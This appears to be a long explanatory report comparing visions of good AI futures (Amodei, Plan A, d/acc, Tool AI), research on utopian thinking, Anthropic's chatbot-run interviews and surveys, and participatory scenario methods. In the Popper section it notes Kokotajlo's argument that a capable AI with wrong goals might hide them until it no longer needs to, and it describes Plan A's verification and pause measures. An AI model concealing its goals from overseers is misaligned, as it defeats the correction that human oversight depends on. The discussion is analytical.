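These accounts disagree most about power. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and military strength, then offer the benefits to countries that support it. Under Plan A, the United States and China accept an enforced tie, and companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. A d/acc society spreads power among communities that can look after themselves. A Chinese official would see a large difference between Amodei's world and Plan A. Amodei's claim that many attempts to imagine a good world seem to lead to roughly the same place may therefore be true of curing cancer, but not of how power is distributed.

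The accounts also differ in how much work people do. Rodriguez and Cox report that in Plan A only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and everyone lives well on a "citizens' dividend". Amodei expects people to stay useful for a while even after AI surpasses them, but says the economy will then need a new arrangement that nobody has yet described well. He worries less about meaning, because he thinks it comes mostly from relationships and people already enjoy plenty of things they aren't the best at. In the Tool AI scenario, public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens, so that people have an income from capital if their wages fall.

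Amodei mostly assumes that AI will be controlled successfully. He writes that an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably has the goals its makers intended, would not want to break laws or harm people, and he leaves unaligned AI to the discussion of risks. This is reasonable for an essay about benefits, but it means the essay can't serve as a plan. Tool AI reduces the control problem by limiting what systems may do by themselves, and d/acc reduces it by making society harder to attack.

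Plan A is the most detailed of these accounts. It estimates that governments could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would help inspectors find many of the rest. Under its proposed deal, two countries would move the chips to licensed sites that both could inspect, publish AI research, and raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI as good as the best human experts, keep it inside guarded data centres and have it work on alignment. If the deal collapsed, they would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that neither could restart the race with far more computing power.

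The public projects have to solve alignment before a country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly training an AI on the missing 1.5% of chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the authors' estimate that this would take more than a decade. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while elected leaders and the Chinese leadership keep running ordinary policy.

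*What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the plan makes cheating visible but objects that people still have to interpret the evidence, for example by deciding whether a gap in the chip records is an accounting error or the start of a secret project. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the US government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies if voters are frightened of AI and dislike those companies. The plan assumes that America makes only good decisions, and this objection is hard to answer under that assumption.

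Readers can also check these worlds with arithmetic. Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000, ten years of such growth would give roughly $12,400, close to China's level, but five years would give only about $5,000. Population growth would further slow the rise in income per person.

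Plan A's dividend grows much faster than its economy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend rises 64-fold, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, while the countries limit economic growth to about one doubling a year, which would make the economy only four times larger over the same period. The two needn't match exactly, because the dividend follows computing power and the dollar amounts allow for rapidly falling prices, but a sceptical economist should examine this gap first.

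Plan A is unusually open about its chances, putting the probability that it or something similar happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Foresight Institute asked outsiders to assess AI Pathways by posting forecasting questions about it on the website Metaculus, with $5,000 in prizes for good comments.

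Most of these authors present one or two futures. *Tomorrow's AI*, a website that the Future of Life Institute launched in August 2025, offers 13, some good and some bad, and leaves readers to decide which to pursue. The Institute describes the site in *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*. This variety is an advantage, at least for visitors who read more than one scenario, because the transport planners in Phadnis's study came to favour whatever suited the one scenario they had read.

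### How the accounts have aged

AI has improved so fast that parts of these accounts are already out of date. Entrants to the 2022 contest wrote before ChatGPT existed, and the contest rules allowed AGI to arrive as late as 2040. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is even roughly right, many of the events in the contest's year-by-year timelines would come too late to help.

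Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. The essay defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can prove unsolved theorems, and works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. By late 2026, AI could prove unsolved theorems. In October, for example, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, with a proof that software checked, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they were less reliable than Amodei's definition requires. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It's too early to judge Amodei's medical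 predictions, because they cover the five to ten years after AI meets the definition.

The Tool AI scenario is dated in another way. In 2025, it could describe limited agency as a direction that developers might choose. Astral Codex Ten describes coding agents as taking over in early 2026, so a government that wanted Tool AI now would have to take agents away from people who use them at work. When a reader of the launch post remarked that hardly anyone in two online surveys had wanted to ban agents, a team member replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as a stage on the way to AGI. Tool AI is easier to defend as a temporary stage, but that leaves open who would decide when the stage is over.

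Scenarios of slow progress have been the least accurate. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios published by the Centre for Future Generations in 2025, includes one in which progress levels off and developers turn to narrower systems. There has been no sign of this so far.

*AI 2027* has done better, although Astral Codex Ten, which credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents, is not a neutral judge. Its later predictions are less certain. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, but in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

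Predictions about what AI will be able to do, and when, become outdated quickly, while a proposal about who should own the robots can stay useful for much longer. Authors could keep their accounts useful for longer by listing which parts depend on a capability or a date. For example, a board that decides what AI tutors may teach about history would make sense in either 2030 or 2045, but an estimate of the number of teachers would not hold for both years.

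### Whether hopeful visions make people act

An entrant in the contest said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that vivid pictures of ambitious projects let people believe they can build something big and new. Psychologists have tested related claims, with mixed results.

Julian Fernando and colleagues ran three studies for *Functions of Utopia* (2018). In the first, which was correlational, people who thought more about ideal societies were also more inclined to criticise their own society and to want to change it, although some used such thoughts as an escape. In the second, the researchers prompted some participants to think about an ideal society, who then expressed stronger intentions to criticise and change the existing one. The third suggested that imagining a utopia has this effect through mental contrasting, in which people picture the ideal and then compare it with the present.

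Heather Barry Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen's *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (2011) reports four experiments that found almost the opposite. In one, women who imagined looking wonderful in fashionable high-heeled shoes had lower blood pressure, which the researchers used as a sign of energy, than women who imagined the experience more critically. In another, students who imagined the coming week going ideally felt less energetic and got less done during that week. Imagining success seems to have given them some of its satisfaction in advance.

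Kappes, Eesha Sharma and Oettingen studied fantasies about solving a public problem, such as a shortage of pain medicine in Sierra Leone (*Positive Fantasies Dampen Charitable Giving When Many Resources Are Demanded*, 2013). People who had imagined an ideal solution were less willing to give when giving required a lot of money, time or effort, but not when the request was small.

These results can be reconciled. Fernando's participants only stated intentions, which takes little effort, while Kappes and Oettingen also measured energy and what people achieved. A reader could finish a hopeful essay with better intentions and less energy to carry them out. Comparing the ideal with the present also matters, because people who only enjoy the ideal may relax, and looking at what stands in the way gives them a reason to act. In Oettingen's other work, this kind of contrast increased commitment when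 people expected to succeed and reduced it when they didn't.

If this is right, a world-builder should describe the obstacles as well as the pleasant day in 2045, and include something readers can realistically do. Plan A starts from a world heading for disaster, so it already contrasts the good future with the obstacles, and Kokotajlo suggests work for engineers and policy staff. Plan A's odds of 5–20% might discourage some of them, but hiding the odds would be dishonest.

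The content of the utopia may matter too. In *Greens or space invaders* (2020), Fernando and colleagues found that an ecological utopia motivated people to seek social change more than a science-fiction one did. Amodei similarly avoids "sci-fi" language because he thinks it puts most people off. A guest on another episode of the Future of Life Institute's contest podcast complained that people associate optimism with a certain Silicon Valley libertarianism and asked for more varied visions.

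None of these experiments tested whether a vision of advanced AI leads people to act. A researcher could give one group the hopeful chapters of Amodei's essay, another the same chapters followed by a list of current obstacles, and a third an unrelated text, then invite everyone to spend half an hour writing to a legislator about AI. The number of letters after a week would be better evidence than people's answers about whether they felt inspired.

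### Blueprints and revisable utopias

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that detailed pictures of an ideal society were dangerous when people did act on them. His argument, from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and the later lecture *Utopia and Violence*, goes roughly like this:

1. Utopian reformers believe that they must settle on the ideal society first, because they can't choose sensible steps without knowing the final aim.
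2. Reason and science can help people choose means, but they can't settle disagreements about ultimate aims.
3. Rebuilding a whole society takes many years and hurts many people. To keep the aim fixed for that long, reformers have to win over opponents or suppress them, and by the second premise argument may not win them over.
4. Reformers who change everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. If they have also silenced complaints, they lose the best remaining evidence of their mistakes.

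Popper concluded that such projects tend towards violence and that the people running them learn little from it. He preferred "piecemeal" reform, in which people tackle the worst evils one at a time and correct errors as they appear. People can often agree on what needs fixing, such as a school's leaking roof, even when they disagree about what the ideal school would be.

The second premise applies well to the accounts of AI, which agree about curing disease but disagree about who should rule. Better forecasts of AI won't settle that disagreement. The third premise is more debatable. A government can't guarantee that its successors will share its aims, but the benefits planners could pursue a goal for ten years while claimants complained loudly, and change the goal if the complaints were good. Popper allowed a piecemeal reformer to have a blueprint in mind, as long as it didn't override what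 people learned along the way.

Advanced AI is also a problem for Popper's alternative, piecemeal reform, which relies on noticing mistakes in time. Kokotajlo argues that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needs to, so developers could get no warning from a small failure. If so, reacting to each problem as it appears isn't cautious. Plan A's long pause and its provision for destroying new data centres are partly an attempt to restore the conditions Popper's method needs. Popper would have most disliked handing nuclear weapons to an AI in 2040, since nobody could be sure of taking them back.

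In *Utopia as Method* (2013), the British sociologist Ruth Levitas treats a utopia as a way of criticising society and exploring alternatives. She argues that whoever proposes one should hold it provisionally and revise it in discussion with others. Her method has three parts. "Archaeology" means identifying the picture of a good society hidden in existing policies and programmes. "Ontology" means asking what sort of people a society would produce and what they would need to flourish. "Architecture" means designing the society's institutions and considering how they would work.

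The archaeological part also applies to Popper's piecemeal reformers, because even a small repair depends on some idea of how things should be. It is a good way to read Amodei too. He worries about an "opt-out problem", in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse AI's benefits and fall further behind. He rejects coercion and hopes that better scientific understanding will help. His argument rests on an unstated assumption that refusal is mostly a mistake. But someone who turns down an AI coach because they want to make their own decisions, including bad ones, may understand the science well.

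Levitas's reply works only if somebody does the revising. AI Pathways came closest to this, with rounds of feedback before publication and a prize for comments afterwards. One reader pointed out that batteries are far too expensive to store several days of power for the self-reliant communities in the d/acc scenario, and suggested alternatives such as pumped hydropower. That problem is easy to fix, but finding out whether people want to live in such a community at all would require a very different group of commenters.

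## Surveys, AI-run interviews and written scenarios

The reader who commented on batteries in the d/acc scenario couldn't say how many people would want to live in a self-reliant community. A workshop can't show that either, because it rarely includes more than fifty people. A survey can reach thousands in a week, but respondents don't hear other people disagree with them, and they can choose only from the futures that the questionnaire's writer included.

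Some researchers now let people answer in their own words. AI can interview tens of thousands of people and sort their answers. Survey respondents can also write short stories about the future, which takes longer than ticking a box but provides more detail.

### 80,508 interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed about AI by the chatbot itself. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The company believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The largest earlier ones it found were the USC Shoah Foundation's video archive and a World Bank project on poverty, with about 60,000 participants each.

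Anthropic's *About Anthropic Interviewer* explains how people and software divide the work. Researchers set the goals, Claude drafts the questions, and the researchers revise them. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language, improvising follow-up questions. Afterwards, software looks for themes and quotations, and researchers help check and interpret them. Anthropic first tested the tool on 1,250 professionals.

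The main question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Many people first talked about productivity. The interviewer then asked what this would make possible, and someone who wanted AI to write their emails might say they wanted more time with their family. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the first answer.

But the follow-up question may also have suggested the answer. One participant, who published their interview as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, wished for help with research and planning, and Claude asked what handing over those tasks would free them to do. This question implies that the point of working faster is to do something else, although some people just like being good at their jobs. One transcript can't show how often this happened.

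Claude then assigned each person to one main category:

| Main wish | Share | What people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Less routine work and more time for difficult problems |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Personal growth, better health or emotional support |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, paperwork and remembering things |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, hobbies and rest |
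| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income and economic security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, climate change or inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting or expanding a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | A patient teacher |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Help with making games, music, films or books |

About 1% did not describe a wish. When Claude asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes.

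Claude could assign each person several categories of worry, and assigned 2.3 on average. The most common worries were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), loss of human autonomy (21.9%), cognitive atrophy, meaning that people stop thinking for themselves (16.3%), and weak governance (14.7%). Misinformation, surveillance and malicious use each came to 13–14%. More people complained that AI is too restricted (11.7%) than worried that it might escape human control or cause extinction (6.7%). About 11% had no concerns.

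The 6.7% does not measure how many people think AI could cause a catastrophe. Claude asked for developments "contrary to your vision or what you value" just after people had described the help they wanted in their own lives, so they would naturally name worries about that help, such as mistakes in their invoices.

Hope and worry often occurred together. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic acknowledges that asking people for a wish and then for threats to that wish could produce some of this overlap, but argues that a simple effect of question order wouldn't explain why the overlap varied so much between topics. This is a fair answer, but question order may affect some topics more than others.

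### What the interviews can't show

Everyone in the study already used Claude and had volunteered to talk about AI, so the results are easy to overstate. Anthropic initially claimed that 67% of people globally view AI positively, then corrected this the day after publication because the figure covered only its interviewees.

The interviews were also spread unevenly across regions. South Asia has about a quarter of the world's people but supplied only about 5,000 interviews, or 6%. People there were more interested in learning (13%, compared with 8.4% overall). Giving South Asia a quarter of the weight, with nothing else changed, would raise the overall share for learning only to about 9.3%, so the uneven geography has little effect on this figure. Weighting can't add the views of people who have never used Claude, who in most countries may want quite different things.

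An open interview also records only what people happen to mention. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), researchers used the transcripts to study questions that the interviewer hadn't asked. Claude had to infer people's occupations from passing remarks, and could work out the career stage of only about half of them. 42% of the interviews gave no clear answer about productivity. The researchers recommend confirming their findings with structured surveys, which is sensible because people may care about a subject they didn't mention.

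It is less clear whether AI interviews people as well as a trained person would. *Can AI interview?* (2026), which randomly assigned 41 participants to a human or an AI interviewer, describes a lack of systematic comparisons. In *AInterviewer* (2026), people and an AI interviewed university students about seeking academic help. Answers to the human interviewers scored 3.8 out of 5 for specificity and answers to the AI scored 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI interviews produced more text overall. The study's own researchers gave the scores, and they do not think AI can replace expert interviewers. Seeking help is also an easier topic than a future society, where a good interviewer might notice that two of someone's wishes conflict.

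Sorting the answers is another source of error. Someone who wants AI to handle their emails so they can leave work on time could fit under professional excellence, life management or time freedom. A small change in Claude's instructions might move thousands of people between these categories. An outside team could test this by sorting a few hundred transcripts without seeing Claude's labels.

Long, personal answers also carry a privacy risk. Li (2026) re-identified some of the scientists whose supposedly anonymous transcripts Anthropic had released from its first test of the tool.

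### Why 9.4% and 48% don't conflict

Anthropic also commissioned a more conventional survey, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Their answers were weighted to match the population by state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. Anthropic's *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026) reports that 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. Helping people with disabilities came second, at 36%.

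Only 9.4% of interviewees had societal transformation as their main wish, a category that includes curing disease and tackling poverty and climate change. The figures don't show that Americans are more public-spirited than Claude users.

A nurse in Ohio who spends two hours a day on patient records might want less paperwork most of all, then more time with her children, and then a cure for Alzheimer's, which her father has. In the interview, Claude would record her main wish as professional excellence, or perhaps as time freedom if she talked about her children. In the survey, with the same wishes, she might well tick curing disease, which would put her in the 48%.

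Several differences in method separate the figures:

- *The sample.* The interviews reached Claude users in 159 countries, and the survey reached Americans, including many who never use AI.
- *The question.* Claude asked what AI would do "for you", and in the published transcript it offered help "with anything in your life". The survey asked about people's hopes for AI, which makes it easier to think of strangers with cancer.
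- *The options.* Interviewees had to think of a wish themselves. Survey respondents chose from a list of 17, and few people who see "curing diseases" on a list will think it a bad idea.
- *The scoring.* Claude kept one wish per person, whereas the survey counted three. If people chose at random, each of the 17 hopes would get about 18% and each of the nine interview categories about 11%.

On that basis, curing disease got nearly three times the share expected by chance, and societal transformation got slightly less than expected. The number of choices therefore explains only part of the gap.

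The interviews are a better example of how much scoring matters, because the same conversations give different figures under different counting rules. Learning was the main wish of 8.4% of people, but 33% mentioned it as a benefit at some point. Time freedom was the main wish of 11.1%, but half mentioned saving time.

Fears are just as hard to compare between the survey and the interviews. Survey respondents looked through 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them and rated each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose 2, "somewhat worried", or higher. By that measure, 64% of Americans were worried about job loss, 56% about becoming mentally dependent on AI and 52% about misinformation. In the interviews, people had to bring up jobs themselves, and 22.3% did. Anthropic also warns against comparing hopes with fears within the survey, because it scored them differently.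 The results therefore don't show, for example, that more Americans fear losing jobs to AI than hope it will cure disease.

In the survey, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. Experience may have reassured daily users, or worried people may avoid AI. Either way, a study of regular users will probably find less worry than there is among the public.

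One experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would take a single random sample and ask half the people what AI should do for them personally and the other half what it should do for society. Within each half, some people would answer in their own words and others would choose from the list. Everyone would then rank their wishes, so researchers could count both first choices and top threes for the same people.

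Even then, a list of wishes doesn't show which future people would want. A cure for Alzheimer's would be welcome in Amodei's coalition of democracies, under Plan A's enforced tie and in the communities of d/acc. The 48% figure doesn't help anyone choose between them, because the survey didn't ask what people would give up for a cure or who should control the AI that found it.

The survey's questions about power are more useful here. Overall, 71% of respondents wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI, as did 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put holding companies legally liable for harm among their top three answers, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing development.

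Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Most Americans want government involved, although few trust it to decide. The Nigerian participants in the Global AI Dialogues also relied on a government they distrusted, but most of them trusted AI developers, so the American figure for AI companies does not hold everywhere.

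### A company that asks about its own product

Anthropic ran both studies and sells the product that many of the answers were about. In the interviews, it also used that product to ask the questions and classify the replies. According to Anthropic's privacy page for the December interviews, the company will use the responses to improve its models and services. Participants may gain some influence this way, but it also means the study served as customer research.

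Anthropic published the 15% and quoted a Claude user whose distorted view of their family Claude had reinforced, so there is no obvious sign that it hid bad news. But a company can also influence a study less visibly, through its choice of questions. Asking about wishes before worries makes the conversation more cheerful, and asking people to imagine a magic wand lets them ignore any drawbacks. If Claude had asked people which uses of AI they would ban, the same week of interviews might have led to a much less flattering report.

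People may also speak differently to an AI. Some may be more polite about AI because an AI is asking, while others may be franker because no person is listening. *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter essay on the study, argues that people confess more easily to a machine that can't judge them. A reader who had run large surveys inside other products replied that simple open questions also draw intensely personal answers. Anthropic could test whether the AI interviewer makes a difference by giving some users a blank text box instead.

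### Writing a story in a survey

Writing a story about job loss, unlike ticking "job loss" in a survey, requires someone to decide at least some of the details, such as whose job it was, who made the decision and what happened afterwards.

For *Anticipating impacts* (2024), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked 156 residents of the EU to write stories about how generative AI might harm the news environment. They did this in August and September 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third had worked in writing or communications, and a third worked in information technology. Each received a short introduction to generative AI and then wrote at least 1,000 characters, in their own language if they wished, with a protagonist from their own group.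 The researchers asked for stories that were creative, specific, believable and plausible, and paid a bonus for the best tenth.

The survey form blocked pasted text to discourage people from using a chatbot to write the story. The researchers also looked for four warning signs: a high score from AI-detection software, less than 20 minutes of writing, less than two minutes on the instructions, and a style that reminded them of ChatGPT. They removed 17 stories that had at least two of these signs and 20 that were off topic, leaving 119. These checks would be much weaker now that an AI agent can type into a form and wait 20 minutes before submitting it.

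Two of the researchers each read 30 stories and listed the harms in them. They compared lists, one of them coded the other stories, and the whole team revised the result. The final version had ten themes, from well-being to security, and dozens of specific harms. In one story, a man called Marcos insists on working as he always has, until people stop calling him. The coders filed it under labour, which is easy to count but leaves out Marcos's belief that he has become old and useless.

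News consumers wrote most about threats to well-being, such as harassment with fake images, while writers concentrated on the quality of journalism. Only the technology workers said much about hacking. A panel of only engineers would probably have missed some of the harm to readers.

The introduction may have suggested some of the harms, since participants read there that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three appear in the final list. The bonus for creative stories could also have encouraged drama. Although the survey covered many countries, 84 of the 119 writers had a degree and 106 were white, so the number of stories on a theme is not a reliable measure of European opinion.

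After writing their scenarios, people said what could reduce the harm and who should be responsible. The most common suggestions were regulation, ethical guidelines for using AI, public education and not using generative AI at all. The researchers had not come across some of the ideas in the debate on the EU's AI Act, such as keeping AI out of political and war reporting altogether.

The survey then asked whether a rule from the draft Act, which would require clear labels on AI-generated content, would change the story. Forty-three people thought the rule would be highly effective, 23 thought it would be partly effective, and 23 thought it wouldn't work. The last group said readers would ignore the labels or get used to them. Some of those who thought the rule would be partly effective compared the labels to warnings on cigarette packets.

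These stories were about harm, so they show what people want to avoid, but the method could easily be used to describe desirable futures too. The benefits planners could ask a thousand claimants for two stories about the same phone call to the agency, one in which it goes badly and one in which it goes well. To write the good version, claimants would have to decide how long the caller waits and who answers, which the planners need to know to define "quickly". Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos also applied scenario writing to chatbots in *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024). Because the AI Act refers to "reasonably foreseeable risks", such stories could also be useful in legal risk assessments.

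### Adding a law to the story

A language model can write such stories in seconds and rewrite them as if a law had been in force. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) tried this in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, using GPT-4 in February 2024, when it was among the best models.

The researchers began with 50 harms from the earlier survey and had GPT-4 write three scenarios for each, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the final text of Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains the transparency rule, and told it to rewrite each scenario with the law in force. Two of the researchers checked whether the scenarios showed the intended harm. Eleven harms failed this check, which left 117 pairs of original and rewritten scenarios. A total of 234 Americans took part, with six reading each pair. Half saw the original version first, and half saw the rewritten one first.

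Raters scored each version from 1 to 5. The average severity of the harm was 3.66 in the original scenarios and fell by 0.38 with the law. Raters also thought fewer people would be affected, though that rating fell by only 0.23. Plausibility was 3.94 in the original scenarios and hardly changed with the law.

The law seemed to help most with copyright, where severity fell by 0.89. Severity fell by 0.72 for autonomy, 0.63 for work, 0.56 for politics and 0.44 for well-being, and by less for media quality and trust in the media. It showed no clear change for education, security or social cohesion.

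These figures don't measure the effect of Article 50. For a label to reduce harm, publishers have to obey the law, and readers have to notice the label and change what they read or believe. In the rewritten scenarios, these things happen because GPT-4 wrote them into the story. In one original scenario, a reader called Mary is trapped in a stream of partisan news. In the rewritten version, the labels lead her to question it and look for opposing articles by human journalists, and the severity rating falls by two points. In another rewritten story, all readers pay attention to a fact-check of an invented political scandal, which the doubters in the earlier survey expected readers not to do.

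The raters could only judge whether the story was believable, and detail often makes a story more believable than it should be. They also knew that one version was a rewrite of the other, so they may have guessed that it was supposed to be better. The ratings for security didn't clearly change, which suggests that they didn't automatically prefer the rewritten stories. A stronger test would add a third version with an irrelevant law, such as one on office chair safety, to see whether the ratings fell anyway. To measure the real effect, researchers would have to label actual news for some readers but not others and compare what the two groups believed.

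Barnett and colleagues describe the effects as "perceived" and recommend the method for brainstorming before expensive trials, which is a suitable use. A ministry could use it to find weak points in a draft law, such as that readers might tire of labels. This was one of the few harms that seemed slightly worse with the law in force, although the change was small enough to be due to chance.

The study also gives a good reason to keep asking people. Before using the list of 50 harms, the researchers asked GPT-4 for scenarios about well-being in general. It wrote about mental harm nine times out of ten and never mentioned physical harm, which some of the European writers had included. Even with the list, it did not produce suitable scenarios about discrimination, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid offensive material. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to repeat the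 test to find out. A model that writes better could also make an ineffective law look more successful.

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos returned to the question of who should act. They matched each measure with whoever would have to take it, asked laypeople which pairs mattered most, and summarised the results in short fact sheets for policymakers. A pair such as "news publishers should label articles written by AI" is more useful to an official than a general wish for transparency. But it shares a weakness with many backcasts, because the publishers haven't agreed to do it.

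## Who takes part and how their visions are combined

If planners ask a thousand claimants to each write a story imagining a good phone call to the benefits agency, they still need to turn those stories into a single rule. That rule depends partly on which claimants they asked and how they combined the stories.

### Recruiting participants

Organisers can invite anyone who wants to come, look for people with particular experience, or draw names by lottery. These methods justify different claims about the results.

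An open invitation is a good way to collect ideas and complaints because it turns nobody away, but organisers can attribute the results only to the people who took part, however many there are. In 2018, the German left-wing movement Aufstehen asked its early supporters what it should stand for, using Polis, software that lets people vote on one another's short statements. With 33,547 participants, this was the largest of the 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff (2026) analysed in *It Takes Three to Converse*. The movement could learn a lot from it about its supporters, but very little about Germans in general.

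Targeted recruitment can show that a problem exists. Eight parents of deaf pupils could convince the ministry in an afternoon that a speech-only AI tutor is useless to their children, but they couldn't say how many other pupils it fails. Officials who choose the parents can also leave out those they expect to be difficult.

Sortition lets organisers claim that a group resembles the population, at least in the traits they balance, but people can decline the invitation. Suppose 30% of a country distrusts AI, and these people accept invitations to a panel on AI half as often as everyone else. They will make up only about 18% of the volunteers, so a panel of 40, the median size in the OECD's data, would include about seven of them instead of twelve. Balancing age, sex and education corrects this only if distrust correlates with those traits, so organisers should also ask volunteers what they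 think of AI and balance the panel on their answers.

Forty people are also too few to reliably include rare views. If one person in fifty holds a view, about 45% of panels would include nobody who holds it, even if the draw were random and everyone accepted. Organisers can invite a few people with rare views as witnesses, who explain their case to the panel but don't vote.

Few organisers of futures exercises try to represent a population. In *Public participation in futuring*, Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen (2024) found 933 papers in English up to January 2022, of which 191 described an actual participatory exercise. They kept the 85 that involved people as citizens or non-experts. Organisers sought out specific groups in 54 of these papers, wanted diversity in 38, and looked for a representative sample in ten. Fifteen papers gave no reason for the choice of participants.

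It is also hard to check how diverse the participants were. Of the 85 papers, 59 described participants' occupations and 48 their ages, but only 29 mentioned gender, 13 mentioned race or ethnicity, and one mentioned social class. Class seems a serious omission for exercises on AI, because someone who lives on wages may see a future without paid work differently from someone who owns shares.

### How much say participants get

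Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four levels of participation. If the ministry were writing its policy on AI tutors, they might look like this:

- *Consult.* Parents rank three policies that officials have written.
- *Include.* Parents discuss the three policies with one another before giving their view.
- *Collaborate.* Parents help to write the policies, and the ministry chooses one.
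- *Own.* Parents play a central part in setting the question, designing the process and deciding the outcome.

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Most projects only consulted people, and project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Participants could influence the user interface in every project, but the AI model behind it in only eight. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing.

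*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four levels to studies that use scenarios. The researchers searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "speculative design" or "scenario writing", and found 555 records. Two of them screened abstracts in batches until they agreed almost perfectly, and then one screened the remaining 355. They excluded 436 papers at this stage and 60 more after reading the full text, which left 59.

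| Level | Studies | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | 21 | Experts in 19, experts and non-experts together in 2 |
| Include | 13 | Experts in 3, non-experts in 2, both in 6, language models in 2 |
| Collaborate | 17 | Experts in 5, non-experts in 5, both in 7 |
| Own | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |
| No participation | 3 | The researchers, who also evaluated them |

Participants had ownership in five of the studies. One was with ovaHimba communities in Namibia, and in another, young Black adults designed the futures they imagined.

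These counts are approximate. Delgado and colleagues class discussion of ready-made policy options as "include", while Barnett and colleagues class it as "consult", so some of the 21 "consult" studies might move up to "include" under the original definition. The review also covers only one library and leaves out short papers, most social science and the journals where futures researchers usually publish. Only 21 of the 59 studies were mainly about AI.

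Barnett and colleagues rated participants' power over the scenarios, not their power over the technology. A community can control its own scenarios about AI even when a company it has no contact with is building the AI.

Barendregt and colleagues used an older scale, Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, which focuses more on power over decisions. They found that 16 of the 85 exercises they reviewed gave citizens real power, and 44 let people speak with no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. The other 25 didn't fit the scale, often because they were research or teaching projects. When an exercise fitted more than one rung, the reviewers chose the highest, so the count of 16 may be too high. One of the 16 began when residents of Korneuburg, an Austrian town, persuaded the local government to draw up planning goals with them. The residents kept their influence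 through a steering committee on which they could vote.

Giving participants more say isn't always more democratic. Korneuburg's residents were planning their own town, but if twenty parents decided a country's policy on AI tutors, they would have power over a million parents who never chose them. A national survey has the opposite problem, since it includes thousands of people but gives each of them only a little influence. The ministry could have a small panel write the policy and then let a much larger group accept or reject it.

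### People who are hard to include

Organisers can't invite people who haven't been born, so they often invite young people instead. Fifteen of the papers that Barendregt and colleagues reviewed describe exercises that specifically selected younger people. Some papers treat the young as people who will be harmed by today's decisions, and others as future decision-makers.

As with the backpacks from 2040, young people can only partly stand in for future generations. Someone born in 2060 will grow up with whatever people decide today and may think it normal, so what that person wants will depend partly on those decisions. It is more useful to ask which decisions that person would find hard to undo than what they would want. One participant could be responsible for raising this question, and the organisers should record the resulting arguments separately from the participants' own wishes because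 they are guesses on someone else's behalf.

People in other countries can answer questions, but they have no vote where the decision is made. A company in California can write a model specification that affects pupils in Lagos, and choosing participants by lottery from American voters would leave those pupils out. Most of the exercises in the futures review took place in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The Global AI Dialogues reached Nigeria, India, Mexico and Bolivia, but not the United States or China, where the leading AI companies are.

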